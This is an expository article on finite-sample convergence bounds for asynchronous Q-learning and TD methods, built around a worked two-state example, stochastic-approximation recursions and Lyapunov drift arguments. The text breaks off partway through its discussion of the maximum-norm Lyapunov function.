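# Finite-sample convergence bounds for asynchronous Q-learning and temporal-difference methods

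## What do Q-learning and TD learning compute, and what is a finite-sample bound?

Q-learning and temporal-difference (TD) learning are two of the oldest algorithms in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time by trial and error. Richard Sutton published TD learning in 1988, and Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Both algorithms keep a table of estimates of how much reward will follow from a given situation, and both correct the table slightly after every observed step. TD learning estimates how good a given policy, or way of choosing actions, is, while Q-learning estimates how good the best policy is and can do so from data produced by a much worse one.

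Researchers have known since the early 1990s that both tables converge to the right values if learning goes on forever. It is harder to determine how long learning must run to get close to those values, and most of the useful answers are recent. In *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees…*, Chen, Maguluri and colleagues (2021) derived explicit upper bounds on the average squared error after a given number of steps, using a single method that covers Q-learning and several forms of TD learning.

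### Decision processes and Bellman operators

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′. Both sets are finite here. Rewards t steps away are weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed H.

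A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when starting in s and following π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation with the first action fixed to be a. In a finite discounted MDP, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, and Q* denotes its Q-function. Given Q*, one can act optimally without knowing the transition rule by choosing the action a with the largest Q*(s, a) in the current state s.

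Both V^π and Q* solve equations of a particular kind. A Bellman operator takes any table of guesses and returns the table that one step of lookahead would give. The evaluation operator for a policy π is

(T^π V)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

and the optimality operator is

(T Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b).

V^π is the unique fixed point of T^π, meaning the only table that T^π leaves unchanged, and Q* is the unique fixed point of T.

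Both operators are contractions, so each has only one fixed point. In the maximum norm, written ‖·‖, the distance between two tables is the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. For any two tables Q₁ and Q₂, the rewards cancel in T Q₁ − T Q₂, so each entry is γ times an average over next states of max_b Q₁(s′, b) − max_b Q₂(s′, b). Two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so ‖T Q₁ − T Q₂‖ ≤ γ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. The same argument without the maxima works for T^π. If the transition rule and rewards are known, we can therefore approximate the fixed point of T by starting from any table and applying T repeatedly, which multiplies the error by at most γ each time. This procedure is called value iteration.

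### A two-state example

An MDP with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9 is enough to show most of what follows. Whichever action the learner takes, the next state is equally likely to be state 1 or state 2. The two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 in state 1, and 0 and 0.5 in state 2.

Since the coin flip doesn't depend on the action, the expected future value is the same after every action. If m is the average optimal value of the two states, the best action in state 1 gives V*(1) = 1 + 0.9m, and the best action in state 2 gives V*(2) = 0.5 + 0.9m. Averaging these gives m = 0.75 + 0.9m, so m = 7.5 and the discounted future value is 0.9m = 6.75. Adding 6.75 to each immediate reward gives Q*.

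| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 + 6.75 = 7.75 | 0 + 6.75 = 6.75 |
| State 2 | 0 + 6.75 = 6.75 | 0.5 + 6.75 = 7.25 |

A policy that picks actions by coin flip does much worse. Its average reward per step is 0.375, and its value function is V^π = (3.875, 3.625), which averages 3.75.

Value iteration from a table of zeros starts with an error of 7.75. The first application of T returns the rewards, which leaves an error of 6.75 in every entry, and each later application multiplies that error by exactly 0.9. The error falls below 0.1 at the 41st application. This is more accuracy than is needed to choose the right actions. The smallest gap between action values is 0.5, in state 2, so any table less than 0.25 from Q* in the maximum norm picks the right action in both states. A bound of 0.25 on the average error would not guarantee this, since a single entry could still have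 a much larger error.

### The updates

Value iteration needs the transition rule, because each entry contains an expectation over next states. TD learning and Q-learning replace the expectation with the one next state that actually occurred. Suppose the learner is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and lands in s′. The basic form of TD learning, TD(0), then makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

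and Q-learning makes the change

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards its target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. The bracketed term is the temporal difference. The method bootstraps, because its target contains a current estimate, which may be badly wrong.

Here are three Q-learning updates in the example, from a table of zeros with α = 0.5.

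| State, action | Reward | Next state | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | Q(1,1): 0 → 0.5 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 | Q(2,2): 0 → 0.475 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.475 = 0.4275 | Q(1,2): 0 → 0.214 |

After three steps the maximum-norm error has fallen from 7.75 to 7.25, and Q(2,1) is still zero because the learner has not tried that pair. The second row also shows the sampling noise. The next state was 1, where the table held 0.5, so the target was 0.95. The other, equally likely next state would have given a target of 0.5. The Bellman operator would have used the average of the two targets, 0.725.

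This noise remains even when the table equals Q*, because the target for any pair is still its correct value plus or minus 0.225, depending on the coin flip. A learner with a fixed step size therefore keeps fluctuating around Q*, while one with a shrinking step size can converge to it.

Applied to the same three transitions, TD(0) would keep one number per state. Its first two updates match those in the table, giving V(1) = 0.5 and V(2) = 0.475. The third transition starts in state 1 again but has reward 0, and its update lowers V(1) to 0.464. TD learning averages over good and bad actions because it estimates the value of the coin-flipping policy that chose them.

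The behavior policy generates the data, and the target policy is the one whose value the algorithm estimates. In the TD(0) run they are the same, so the learning is on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy because the coin-flipping policy generates the data, but the maximum in the update moves the table towards 7.75, 6.75, 6.75 and 7.25, which are the values of a different policy.

### One trajectory at a time

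The updates above are asynchronous because each changes only one entry. In the synchronous version, the learner has a simulator that can produce a next state from any pair on request. The standard name for this simulator, used in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), is a generative model. (The first author of that work is Yuxin Chen; the Lyapunov paper's is Zaiwei Chen.) At each iteration, the learner draws a fresh, independent next state for every pair and updates the whole table. In the example, one synchronous iteration of Q-learning uses four samples and one asynchronous step uses one, so a fair comparison counts observed transitions rather than iterations.

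Independent samples are easier to analyze than a single trajectory because all entries are updated equally often and no sample depends on earlier ones. On a trajectory, the MDP and the behavior policy determine which state-action pairs the learner visits, so some pairs may come up rarely. Each transition also starts in the state where the last one ended, so successive samples are dependent.

Two numbers measure the severity of this problem. One is the minimum visit probability p_min, the smallest long-run fraction of steps spent at any entry of the table. Take a chain that moves from state A to state B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3. Its stationary distribution is 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, because the flow out of A, 0.75 × 0.1, then equals the flow out of B, 0.25 × 0.3. For a table with one entry per state, p_min is therefore 0.25, and the entry for B is updated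 once every four steps on average. Q-learning has an entry for each state–action pair. If the behavior policy takes some action in state B only one time in ten, that pair has probability 0.025 and an average wait of 40 steps between updates. With S states and A actions, p_min cannot exceed 1/(SA), so it is small for large tables even if the behavior policy spreads its visits as evenly as possible.

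The second number, the mixing time, describes how quickly dependence on the starting state fades. If the A–B chain starts in B, the probability of being in A after k steps differs from its long-run value of 0.75 by 0.75 × 0.6ᵏ. If it starts in A, the difference is only 0.25 × 0.6ᵏ. With two states, this difference is the total-variation distance, which in general is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The mixing time t_α is the number of steps until the distance is at most α from the worst start. Here it is 3 steps for α = 0.25 and 9 steps for α = 0.01. Because the distance falls geometrically, t_α grows only like log(1/α). Every finite chain has this geometric decay if it can get from any state to any other (irreducibility) and does not cycle with a fixed period (aperiodicity). Chen and colleagues' monograph fixes the precision at 1/4,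 while the Lyapunov paper by Chen and colleagues ties it to the step size, which is why α denotes both.

Visit probability and mixing time can vary separately. Dividing both switching probabilities by ten, to 0.01 and 0.03, leaves p_min unchanged because the chain still spends a quarter of its time in B. But the distance now shrinks by a factor of only 0.96 per step, and the two mixing times become 27 and 106. The learner sees long runs of A and then long runs of B, so a hundred consecutive observations may contain little information about one of the two states.

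The two-state MDP's trajectory is about as favorable as a trajectory can be. Under a coin-flipping behavior policy, each state–action pair has probability 1/4, the highest minimum possible with four pairs, and after one step the current pair is independent of the starting one. Consecutive transitions are still dependent, because the next state in one update is the starting state of the following update. Only transitions at least two steps apart are independent.

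### What a finite-sample bound adds

A convergence theorem for Q-learning shows that, with probability 1, ‖Q_k − Q*‖ tends to 0 as the number of steps k grows. This describes only the limit, so the error could shrink like 1/k or like 1/log log k. After a million steps, the first is one millionth and the second is still about 0.38.

A finite-sample bound gives, for each k past some explicit starting point, a number that the error does not exceed in a stated sense. There are two common senses. A mean-square bound has the form

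E‖Q_k − Q*‖² ≤ B(k),

where the expectation runs over all the randomness in the data and B is an explicit function of k, the step size, γ, p_min and the mixing time. A high-probability bound says instead that ‖Q_k − Q*‖ ≤ ε except with probability at most δ. Setting B(k) equal to ε² and solving for k gives a sample complexity, the number of transitions that suffices for accuracy ε.

Bounds on the mean error and high-probability bounds can be converted into each other, but the two conversions loosen the bound by different amounts. By Markov's inequality, a mean-square error of B(k) means that the probability of an error above ε is at most B(k)/ε². For a fixed ε, making this bound 100 times smaller requires B(k) to be 100 times smaller, whereas a direct high-probability bound usually depends on the failure probability δ only through log(1/δ). For the reverse conversion, Chen and colleagues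 use the fact that with rewards in [0, 1] and a sensible starting table, the error never exceeds H. If the error stays below ε except with probability δ, its mean is at most ε + δH, and choosing δ = ε/(2H) keeps this below 2ε.

A finite-sample bound's explicit dependence on the problem is often more useful than its numerical value. As the same monograph notes, the early asymptotic analyses let the sample size go to infinity while holding the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon fixed. The effect of those quantities on the speed of learning is then hidden in a constant. But these quantities grow in applications, and a practitioner who doubles the horizon wants to know whether to expect to need twice the data or a million times as much. A finite-sample bound can also cover a fixed step size, where the jitter of ±0.225 in the example rules out convergence to Q*, by limiting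 how large the remaining error can be.

Such a bound is an upper limit and may be far above the true value. It also depends on p_min and the mixing time, which are not known in advance when the environment is unknown. The bound is most reliable for showing how the amount of data required scales, but only a matching lower bound can rule out that this scaling results from a loose proof.

### Convergence proofs and the first rates

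Q-learning and TD learning both build on stochastic approximation, a method that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied in 1951 for solving an equation when each evaluation of the function is noisy. The method moves the current guess a small step towards each noisy evaluation. The classical conditions on the step sizes α₁, α₂, … are that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The infinite sum lets the guess travel any distance from its starting point, and the finite sum of squares limits the accumulated noise. Step sizes αₖ = 1/k^ω meet both conditions when 1/2 < ω ≤ 1.

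Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first detailed proof that Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1 if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and stores the values in a table. Their argument was specific to Q-learning, but two 1994 papers connected the algorithm to the general theory of stochastic approximation. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh extended a classical stochastic approximation theorem to contractions in the maximum norm, with Q-learning and a family of TD methods as special cases. Tsitsiklis proved convergence for a broad class of asynchronous algorithms that includes Q-learning, and relaxed some of Watkins and Dayan's conditions, including the requirement that the costs at each stage be bounded.

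Many early proofs let each entry have its own step size, which shrinks with the number of visits to that entry. Programmers more often use a single step size that shrinks with the total number of steps. This makes the proof harder, because the step sizes applied to an entry then depend on when the trajectory visits it. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved this version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers Q-learning on a single trajectory from a fixed behavior policy, with an irreducible and aperiodic chain of state–action pairs and step sizes 1/(t+2)^ν for ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang calls the lower limit of 2/3 an artifact of the proof technique. A companion theorem covers TD learning with linear function approximation, where a weighted sum of features replaces the table. Zhang formalized these results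 because a series of published convergence proofs in the field later turned out to have gaps. The formalization establishes convergence but not rates, which are a planned extension. Its Lyapunov argument is already close to the one in the Lyapunov paper.

The first result on speed came in 1998. Szepesvari, in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, assumed that state–action pairs arrive as independent draws from a fixed distribution and that each entry's step size is one over its visit count. His method was to compare Q-learning with an easier process in which the true Q* replaces the current table inside the target, so that each entry simply averages independent noisy observations, and then to bound the gap between the two. With R for the ratio of the smallest to the largest sampling probability, the error is eventually at most a constant times

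1/t^(R(1−γ))

whenever R(1−γ) is below 1/2. Otherwise the rate is √(log log t / t), about as good as ordinary averaging.

The two-state example satisfies Szepesvari's sampling assumption with R = 1, so the exponent is 0.1, and reducing the bound tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times as many steps, for a problem with four unknown numbers. The result is still asymptotic because the constant is unspecified and the inequality holds only after some unspecified time. Szepesvari pointed out that large-deviation theory, which bounds the probability of rare fluctuations, could make it non-asymptotic. He also observed that estimating the transition probabilities by simple averages and solving the resulting MDP would converge faster than Q-learning with these step sizes.

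Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, traced Q-learning's slow convergence to the step size. They proved that the convergence rate depends polynomially on the horizon H with steps of 1/t^ω, where 1/2 < ω < 1. With steps of 1/t, the dependence is exponential in H, and they used a simple example to prove that no better analysis could remove it.

The choice of step sizes can greatly affect the speed of convergence even in a problem with one state, one action and zero reward, where the correct value is 0. If the estimate starts at 1, each update multiplies it by 1 − (1−γ)α_k, because the target is γ times the current estimate. When γ is near 1, the target stays close to the estimate and each update removes little of the error. With α_k = 1/k, the product of these factors shrinks like 1/k^(1−γ). Halving the error therefore takes 2^H times as many updates, where H = 1/(1−γ).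 That is about a thousand times as many for H = 10 and about 10³⁰ times as many for H = 100. For γ = 0.9, bringing the estimate down to 0.01 takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ updates with α_k = 1/k, but about 100,000 with α_k = 1/k^0.8. It takes only 990 with α_k = 1/(1 + (1−γ)k), which also shrinks like 1/k but is about H times larger for large k. In that case the product telescopes to exactly 1/(1 + (1−γ)k). All three schedules satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, so the convergence theorems apply equally to all of them despite these differences in speed.

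## How can one-entry-at-a-time updates be written as stochastic approximation?

Robbins and Monro's method updates its whole estimate at each step, while Q-learning on a trajectory updates only one entry of its table. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Tsitsiklis (1994) gave each entry its own step size, which is zero whenever the learner does not update that entry. Chen and colleagues keep a single step size for the whole table and treat the choice of entry as part of the noise. Asynchronous Q-learning then has the same form as any other stochastic approximation, so a general theorem can cover it.

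### The recursion

The general form is

x_{k+1} = x_k + α_k ( F(x_k, Y_k) − x_k + w_k ).

Here x_k is the estimate after k steps, a vector of d numbers, and α_k is the step size. Y_k is the random data for step k, and Y₀, Y₁, … form a Markov chain with finitely many states. The operator F takes the current estimate and the data and returns a full vector, the target towards which the estimate moves. The last term, w_k, is additional noise with mean zero given the past. The goal is to find the vector x* that equals the average of F(x*, Y) when Y follows the chain's stationary distribution.

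For Q-learning, x_k is the table Q_k and Y_k is the observed transition (S_k, A_k, S_{k+1}). The operator uses an indicator, written 1{·}, which is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise:

[F(Q, s₀, a₀, s₁)](s, a) = Q(s, a) + 1{(s, a) = (s₀, a₀)} · [ r(s₀, a₀) + γ max_b Q(s₁, b) − Q(s₀, a₀) ].

At the visited pair, the two copies of Q(s₀, a₀) cancel and F returns the usual Q-learning target. Subtracting Q_k and multiplying by α_k gives the Q-learning increment. At every other pair the indicator is 0, so F returns the old value and the entry does not change. The recursion therefore reproduces Q-learning exactly, with w_k = 0.

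Before the second update of the two-state example, the table had 0.5 for the pair (1,1) and zero elsewhere. The transition was (2, 2, 1), so F returns 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.95 for the pairs (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). Moving the table halfway to that vector changes only the last entry, to 0.475, as before.

If rewards were random, w_k could hold the difference between the observed reward and its mean. Other choices of F and Y_k give n-step TD, TD(λ) and V-trace. Step sizes based on visit counts do not fit this form directly, because α_k is the same number for every entry. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a variant with such step sizes.

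### The averaged operator

For a fixed transition y, the equation F(Q, y) = Q only requires one entry of Q to match one sampled target. The other entries can be anything, so a single transition isn't enough to identify Q*. Averaging over transitions gives the equation that identifies Q*.

Let d(s) be the long-run fraction of steps that the chain spends in state s, and let π_b be the behavior policy. The learner then visits the pair (s, a) with long-run probability p(s, a) = d(s)π_b(a | s). On such a visit the expected target, averaged over next states, is (T Q)(s, a), where T is the Bellman optimality operator. On all other steps the entry keeps its value. The average of F is therefore

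[F̄(Q)](s, a) = p(s, a) (T Q)(s, a) + (1 − p(s, a)) Q(s, a).

In matrix form this is F̄(Q) = N T(Q) + (I − N)Q, where I is the identity matrix and N is the diagonal matrix of visit probabilities. Chen and colleagues, who write H for T, call F̄ the asynchronous Bellman operator. Each entry of F̄(Q) is the expected value of that entry after the learner applies the Bellman operator to it with probability p(s, a) and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

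This averaging requires the visit probabilities to converge to fixed values. Tsitsiklis therefore avoided averaging arguments, because he wanted to let the choice of the next pair depend on past experience. The averaged operator above assumes one fixed behavior policy.

If every visit probability is positive, F̄ has the same fixed point as T. This follows from F̄(Q) − Q = N(T(Q) − Q), which is zero only when T(Q) = Q, meaning Q = Q*. The behavior policy therefore affects how fast the table approaches Q* but not the fixed point.

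The contraction property takes one more step. For any two tables, the difference between F̄(Q₁) and F̄(Q₂) at the pair (s, a) is at most

p(s, a) γ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ + (1 − p(s, a)) ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ = [ 1 − p(s, a)(1 − γ) ] ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖,

because T shrinks distances in the maximum norm by γ and an unchanged entry keeps its full difference. The bracket is largest at the least-visited pair. So F̄ is a contraction in the maximum norm with factor

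β = 1 − p_min(1 − γ).

No factor smaller than β holds for all pairs of tables. If Q₁ exceeds Q₂ by the same constant everywhere, T multiplies that constant by exactly γ, and the difference at the least-visited state-action pair is multiplied by exactly β.

The proof works one entry at a time because N is diagonal. *V-SHARE* (Saha, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) studies variants of Q-learning that apply each correction to every action at the visited state, so that an observation of one action also informs the estimates for the others. The matrix multiplying T(Q) − Q then has nonzero off-diagonal entries, and the argument above no longer applies. The paper's algorithm recovers the contraction by adding a separate correction for the action taken, with an adjustable weight divided by that action's probability. Its sufficient condition for this requires a large weight, above 9 in the two-state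 example.

### What the larger contraction factor means

In the two-state example every pair has visit probability 1/4, so β = 1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.975, compared with 0.9 for the synchronous operator T. Starting from a table of zeros, the maximum-norm error first falls below 0.1 after 171 applications of F̄, compared with 41 applications of T.

Most of this difference arises because an application of T updates all four entries, while F̄ describes the average effect of a step that updates only one. The 41 applications of T therefore make 164 entry updates, compared with 171 for the one-entry steps. When visits are spread evenly, asynchronous updating needs only slightly more entry updates.

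Uneven visits weaken the convergence guarantee. If the least-visited of the four pairs comes up once in 40 steps, β rises to 0.9975, and the bound guarantees that the error halves within 277 applications of F̄, compared with 28 under even visits. Saha and colleagues call this the rare-action bottleneck when the cause is an action that the behavior policy seldom takes. More refined analyses show the same dependence. In Chen and colleagues' monograph, the leading term of the sample complexity has 1/p_min where the synchronous result has the number of state–action pairs.

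The step size slows the expected progress further. Moving a fraction α of the way towards F̄(Q) multiplies the distance to Q* by at most 1 − α(1 − β). The guaranteed reduction per step is therefore αp_min(1 − γ), or αp_min/H, where H is the effective horizon. In the two-state example with α = 0.1, this reduction is 0.25%.

The factor β is a worst case, and the error in a particular table may shrink faster. Suppose the rare pair's action is suboptimal, its value is underestimated, and the rest of the table is correct. The target for the rare pair is then correct on average, so each application multiplies its expected error by 1 − p_min, or 0.975 instead of 0.9975. The larger factor applies when the targets are as wrong as the entry itself, as they usually are early in learning.

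### Expected step and noise

Adding and subtracting F̄(Q_k) splits the update into two parts:

Q_{k+1} = Q_k + α_k ( F̄(Q_k) − Q_k ) + α_k ( F(Q_k, Y_k) − F̄(Q_k) ).

The first part is the expected step, which moves the table closer to Q*. The second is the Markovian noise, the difference between the update from the observed transition and the average update. With α = 0.5, the second update in the example splits as follows.

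| | Q(1,1) | Q(1,2) | Q(2,1) | Q(2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected step | 0.091 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.091 |
| Markovian noise | −0.091 | −0.028 | −0.028 | 0.384 |
| Actual change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |

The noise cancels the expected step in three entries and is four times as large as the expected step in the fourth. About 0.272 of the 0.384 in noise arises because the learner visited this pair and no other, and the remaining 0.1125 because the next state happened to be the one with the higher estimated value.

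These two sources behave differently near the solution. At Q*, the expected target for every pair equals its current value, so the choice of pair doesn't affect the expected update, and only the variation in next states remains. The noise at Q* therefore has mean zero given the current pair and the whole past, which Zhang and Xie (2026) use in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*. The part of the noise that depends on where the trajectory has been grows with the remaining Bellman error, T(Q) − Q.

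*Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Qu and Wierman, 2020) divides the update differently. It tracks the visited entry separately, as Tsitsiklis did, and counts only the variation in rewards and next states as noise. This noise is bounded and has mean zero given the past, and the operator is still T with its factor γ. The difficulty is now in how entries are visited. The analysis assumes that there are a number of steps τ and a probability σ > 0 such that, whatever happened up to τ steps ago, each entry has at least probability σ of being the current one.

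A chain that mixes to within 1/4 in t steps meets the condition with σ = p_min/2 and τ = ⌈log₂(2/p_min)⌉ · t. For the A–B chain, this gives σ = 0.125 and τ = 9. The version that switches ten times less often has the same σ but τ = 81.

Qu and Wierman's form uses more of Q-learning's specific structure than the Lyapunov framework does. In the journal version of the Lyapunov paper, *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Markovian Stochastic Approximation* (2023), Chen, Maguluri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework ignores both the one-entry structure and the boundedness of Q-learning's estimates. They accept a weaker sample complexity for Q-learning so that their theorem also covers algorithms such as V-trace, whose estimates have no uniform bound.

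### Why the noise is not independent

For a fixed table, the Markovian noise averages to zero over the stationary distribution, by the definition of F̄. But given the recent past, some transitions are more likely than they are under that distribution. In TD(0) on the A–B chain, a learner now in A has probability 0.248 of updating B's entry ten steps later, close to the long-run value of 0.25. On the slower chain, this probability is only 0.084, so the expected change to B's entry at that step is about a third of what the averaged operator would give.

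The table Q_k also depends on the trajectory. With independent samples, the data Y_k at step k are independent of Q_k, so the noise has mean zero whatever Q_k is. On a trajectory, recent states influence Q_k and also help predict Y_k. The product of an error that depends on Q_k and noise that depends on Y_k can therefore have a nonzero mean, even if each factor has mean zero.

In *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, Huo, Chen and Xie (2022) determined the long-run bias of recursions that are linear in the estimate, including TD(0). With a constant step size and Markovian data, the long-run mean of the estimate generally differs from the true solution by an amount roughly proportional to the step size. This bias is zero when the data are independent. Averaging many successive estimates removes their fluctuations but not the bias.

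The bias can be computed exactly for TD(0) in the two-state example under the coin-flipping policy. With α = 0.5, the long-run mean of V(1) is 3.872, while the true value is 3.875. The states are independent coin flips here, so this small error comes entirely from the overlap between successive transitions. If the state instead changes on only one step in twenty, with everything else the same, the true value of state 1 becomes 4.408 and the long-run mean is 4.287, so the bias is more than forty times as large. Reducing α to 0.05 lowers this bias from 0.12 to 0.014.

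The maximum in Q-learning's target makes the update nonlinear, which adds another source of bias. Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize*, showed that for smooth nonlinear updates the leading bias has three parts, which come from the Markovian data, the nonlinearity and their interaction. The maximum is not smooth where two actions tie. Zhang and Xie found that Q-learning's long-run bias is of order α if every state has a unique best action. If some state has tied best actions, and the value of the next state is random after every state-action pair, the bias is of order √α, which is much larger than α for small step sizes.

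A finite-sample proof therefore has to bound the average effect of the Markovian noise at each step, and can't simply set it to zero.

### The four assumptions

Chen and colleagues' theorem requires the recursion to have four properties. The Q-learning recursion has them if rewards are between 0 and 1, the behavior policy gives every action positive probability in every state, and the chain of states is irreducible and aperiodic.

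| Assumption | Requirement | Source in Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz F | For every y, ‖F(x₁, y) − F(x₂, y)‖ ≤ A₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ | The form of the update |
| Contractive F̄ | ‖F̄(x₁) − F̄(x₂)‖ ≤ β‖x₁ − x₂‖ with β < 1 | Every action tried; irreducible chain |
| Geometric mixing | The chain Y_k is within Cρᵏ of its stationary distribution after k steps, with ρ < 1 | Irreducible, aperiodic chain |
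| Martingale noise | w_k has mean zero given the past, and ‖w_k‖ ≤ A₂‖x_k‖ + B₂ | w_k = 0 |

The Lipschitz condition limits how much one transition can magnify the difference between two tables. In Q-learning, the updated tables differ at the visited entry by at most γ times the original distance between them, and their differences at other entries are unchanged, so A₁ = 1 is enough. Chen and colleagues use the looser value 2. They also need a bound on F at the zero table. There, F returns the reward in one entry and zero elsewhere, so its norm is at most 1. The fourth assumption, which concerns the extra noise, holds trivially here. In the general theorem, it allows this noise to grow in proportion to the estimate, while Qu and Wierman require a fixed bound.

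The contraction requires p_min > 0, which needs both irreducibility and the condition on the policy. Irreducibility gives every state positive long-run probability, and the policy condition extends this to every state-action pair. If the learner never tries some pair, that pair's entry never changes, β equals 1, and F̄ has a different fixed point for every value of the entry. Suppose the learner in the two-state example starts from zeros and never takes action 1 in state 1. Then Q(1,1) stays at zero, and the other entries approach 2.25, 2.25 and 2.75 instead of 6.75, 6.75 and 7.25. These estimates are wrong even though the learner visits their pairs, because their targets include the value of state 1.

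Transitions mix as states do, but one step later. Given the transition (s₀, a₀, s₁), the distribution of later transitions depends only on s₁. Actions and next states then follow the same probabilities as in the stationary distribution, so any remaining discrepancy comes from the distribution of states. Chen and colleagues show that the total-variation distance for transitions after k + 1 steps equals the distance for states after k steps. Transitions therefore mix geometrically too, and the product αt_α, which must be small for the proof to work, tends to zero as the step size shrinks.

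Aperiodicity is needed only for the mixing assumption. A chain that alternates between two states spends half its time in each, so the averaged operator exists and still contracts. But the chain is back at its starting state after any even number of steps, and its distance to the stationary distribution never falls below 1/2. The mixing time is therefore infinite for any tolerance below 1/2, and the theorem does not apply. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, proved a finite-sample bound for irreducible chains that may be periodic, so the restriction comes from the proof technique, not from Q-learning.

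## Which Lyapunov function works when the contraction is in the maximum norm?

In Q-learning, the expected step moves the table towards Q* while the noise pushes it in random directions. A finite-sample proof needs a single measure of error that falls on average whenever the error is large and barely changes under small random pushes. Such a measure is called a Lyapunov function, a term from the stability theory of differential equations. The squared Euclidean error works if F̄ contracts in the Euclidean norm. But in Q-learning F̄ contracts in the maximum norm, and neither obvious choice works, because the squared Euclidean error can rise and the squared maximum norm is too sensitive to noise.

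### The drift method

Let Δ_k = x_k − x* be the error after k steps, with a fixed step size α. The drift method looks for a nonnegative function M and positive constants c and C such that

E[M(Δ_{k+1})] ≤ (1 − cα) E[M(Δ_k)] + Cα².

Applying this inequality k times gives

E[M(Δ_k)] ≤ (1 − cα)^k M(Δ_0) + Cα/c,

because the noise terms add up to at most Cα²(1 + (1 − cα) + (1 − cα)² + …) = Cα/c. The first term shows how fast the starting error disappears, and the second is a floor that shrinks with the step size. The method depends on the noise entering at order α² while the drift, −cα, is of order α. If the noise entered at order α as well, the floor would be C/c however small the step size.

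Suppose first that F̄ contracts with factor β in the Euclidean norm ‖·‖₂, and that the only noise is a term w_k with mean zero given the past and mean square at most σ². (Dependence between samples adds another error term, which needs its own argument.) Take M(Δ) = ½‖Δ‖₂². Expanding the square gives

M(Δ_{k+1}) = M(Δ_k) + α⟨Δ_k, F̄(x_k) − x_k + w_k⟩ + (α²/2)‖F̄(x_k) − x_k + w_k‖₂²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. In expectation, w_k drops out of the middle term. Since F̄(x*) = x*, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds what remains:

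⟨Δ_k, F̄(x_k) − F̄(x*)⟩ − ‖Δ_k‖₂² ≤ −(1 − β)‖Δ_k‖₂² = −2(1 − β)M(Δ_k).

The last term is at most α²(4M(Δ_k) + σ²/2) on average. If α ≤ (1 − β)/4, half of the drift offsets the 4α²M(Δ_k) term, and the inequality holds with c = 1 − β and C = σ²/2. The expected squared error therefore settles at or below ασ²/(1 − β). This argument applies to on-policy TD learning because its operator contracts in a Euclidean norm that weights each state by how often the learner visits it.

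### Where the squared Euclidean error fails

Contraction in the maximum norm does not imply contraction in the Euclidean norm. Take two states that both move to state 1, with γ = 0.9, and a learner that uses a simulator to update both entries with equal weight. If the current error is x = (x₁, x₂), the expected step points in the direction

γPx − x = (−0.1x₁, 0.9x₁ − x₂),

where P is the transition matrix. At x = (1, 0.414) this direction is (−0.1, 0.486), and its inner product with x is about +0.10. The expected step therefore increases the squared Euclidean error.

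With α = 0.1 and no noise, the squared Euclidean error rises from 1.171 to 1.194 in one step, reaches 1.308 after ten, and drops below its starting value only at the 24th. The maximum-norm error, however, falls by 1% at every step. Bootstrapping causes the Euclidean error to rise because state 2's target contains the estimate for state 1, so state 1's large error spreads to state 2 faster than it shrinks in state 1. The maximum norm measures only the larger of the two errors.

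Different weights would fix this example, because the weighted sum of squared errors falls from every starting point if state 1's weight is more than 2.025 times state 2's. But a policy that moved both states to state 2 would need the reverse weighting, so no pair of weights works for both policies. The maximum in Q-learning's target can switch between policies as the table changes, and the transitions are unknown when learning starts.

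### Why not use the squared maximum norm?

The function ½‖x‖², where ‖·‖ is the maximum norm, decreases along the expected step, but zero-mean noise can increase it on average by an amount proportional to the size of the noise rather than its square. Suppose the error is (1, 1) and noise moves the first entry up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. An upward move raises the maximum to 1.01, while a downward move leaves it at 1 because the second entry is still 1. The maximum therefore rises by 0.005 on average, which is half the size of the noise.

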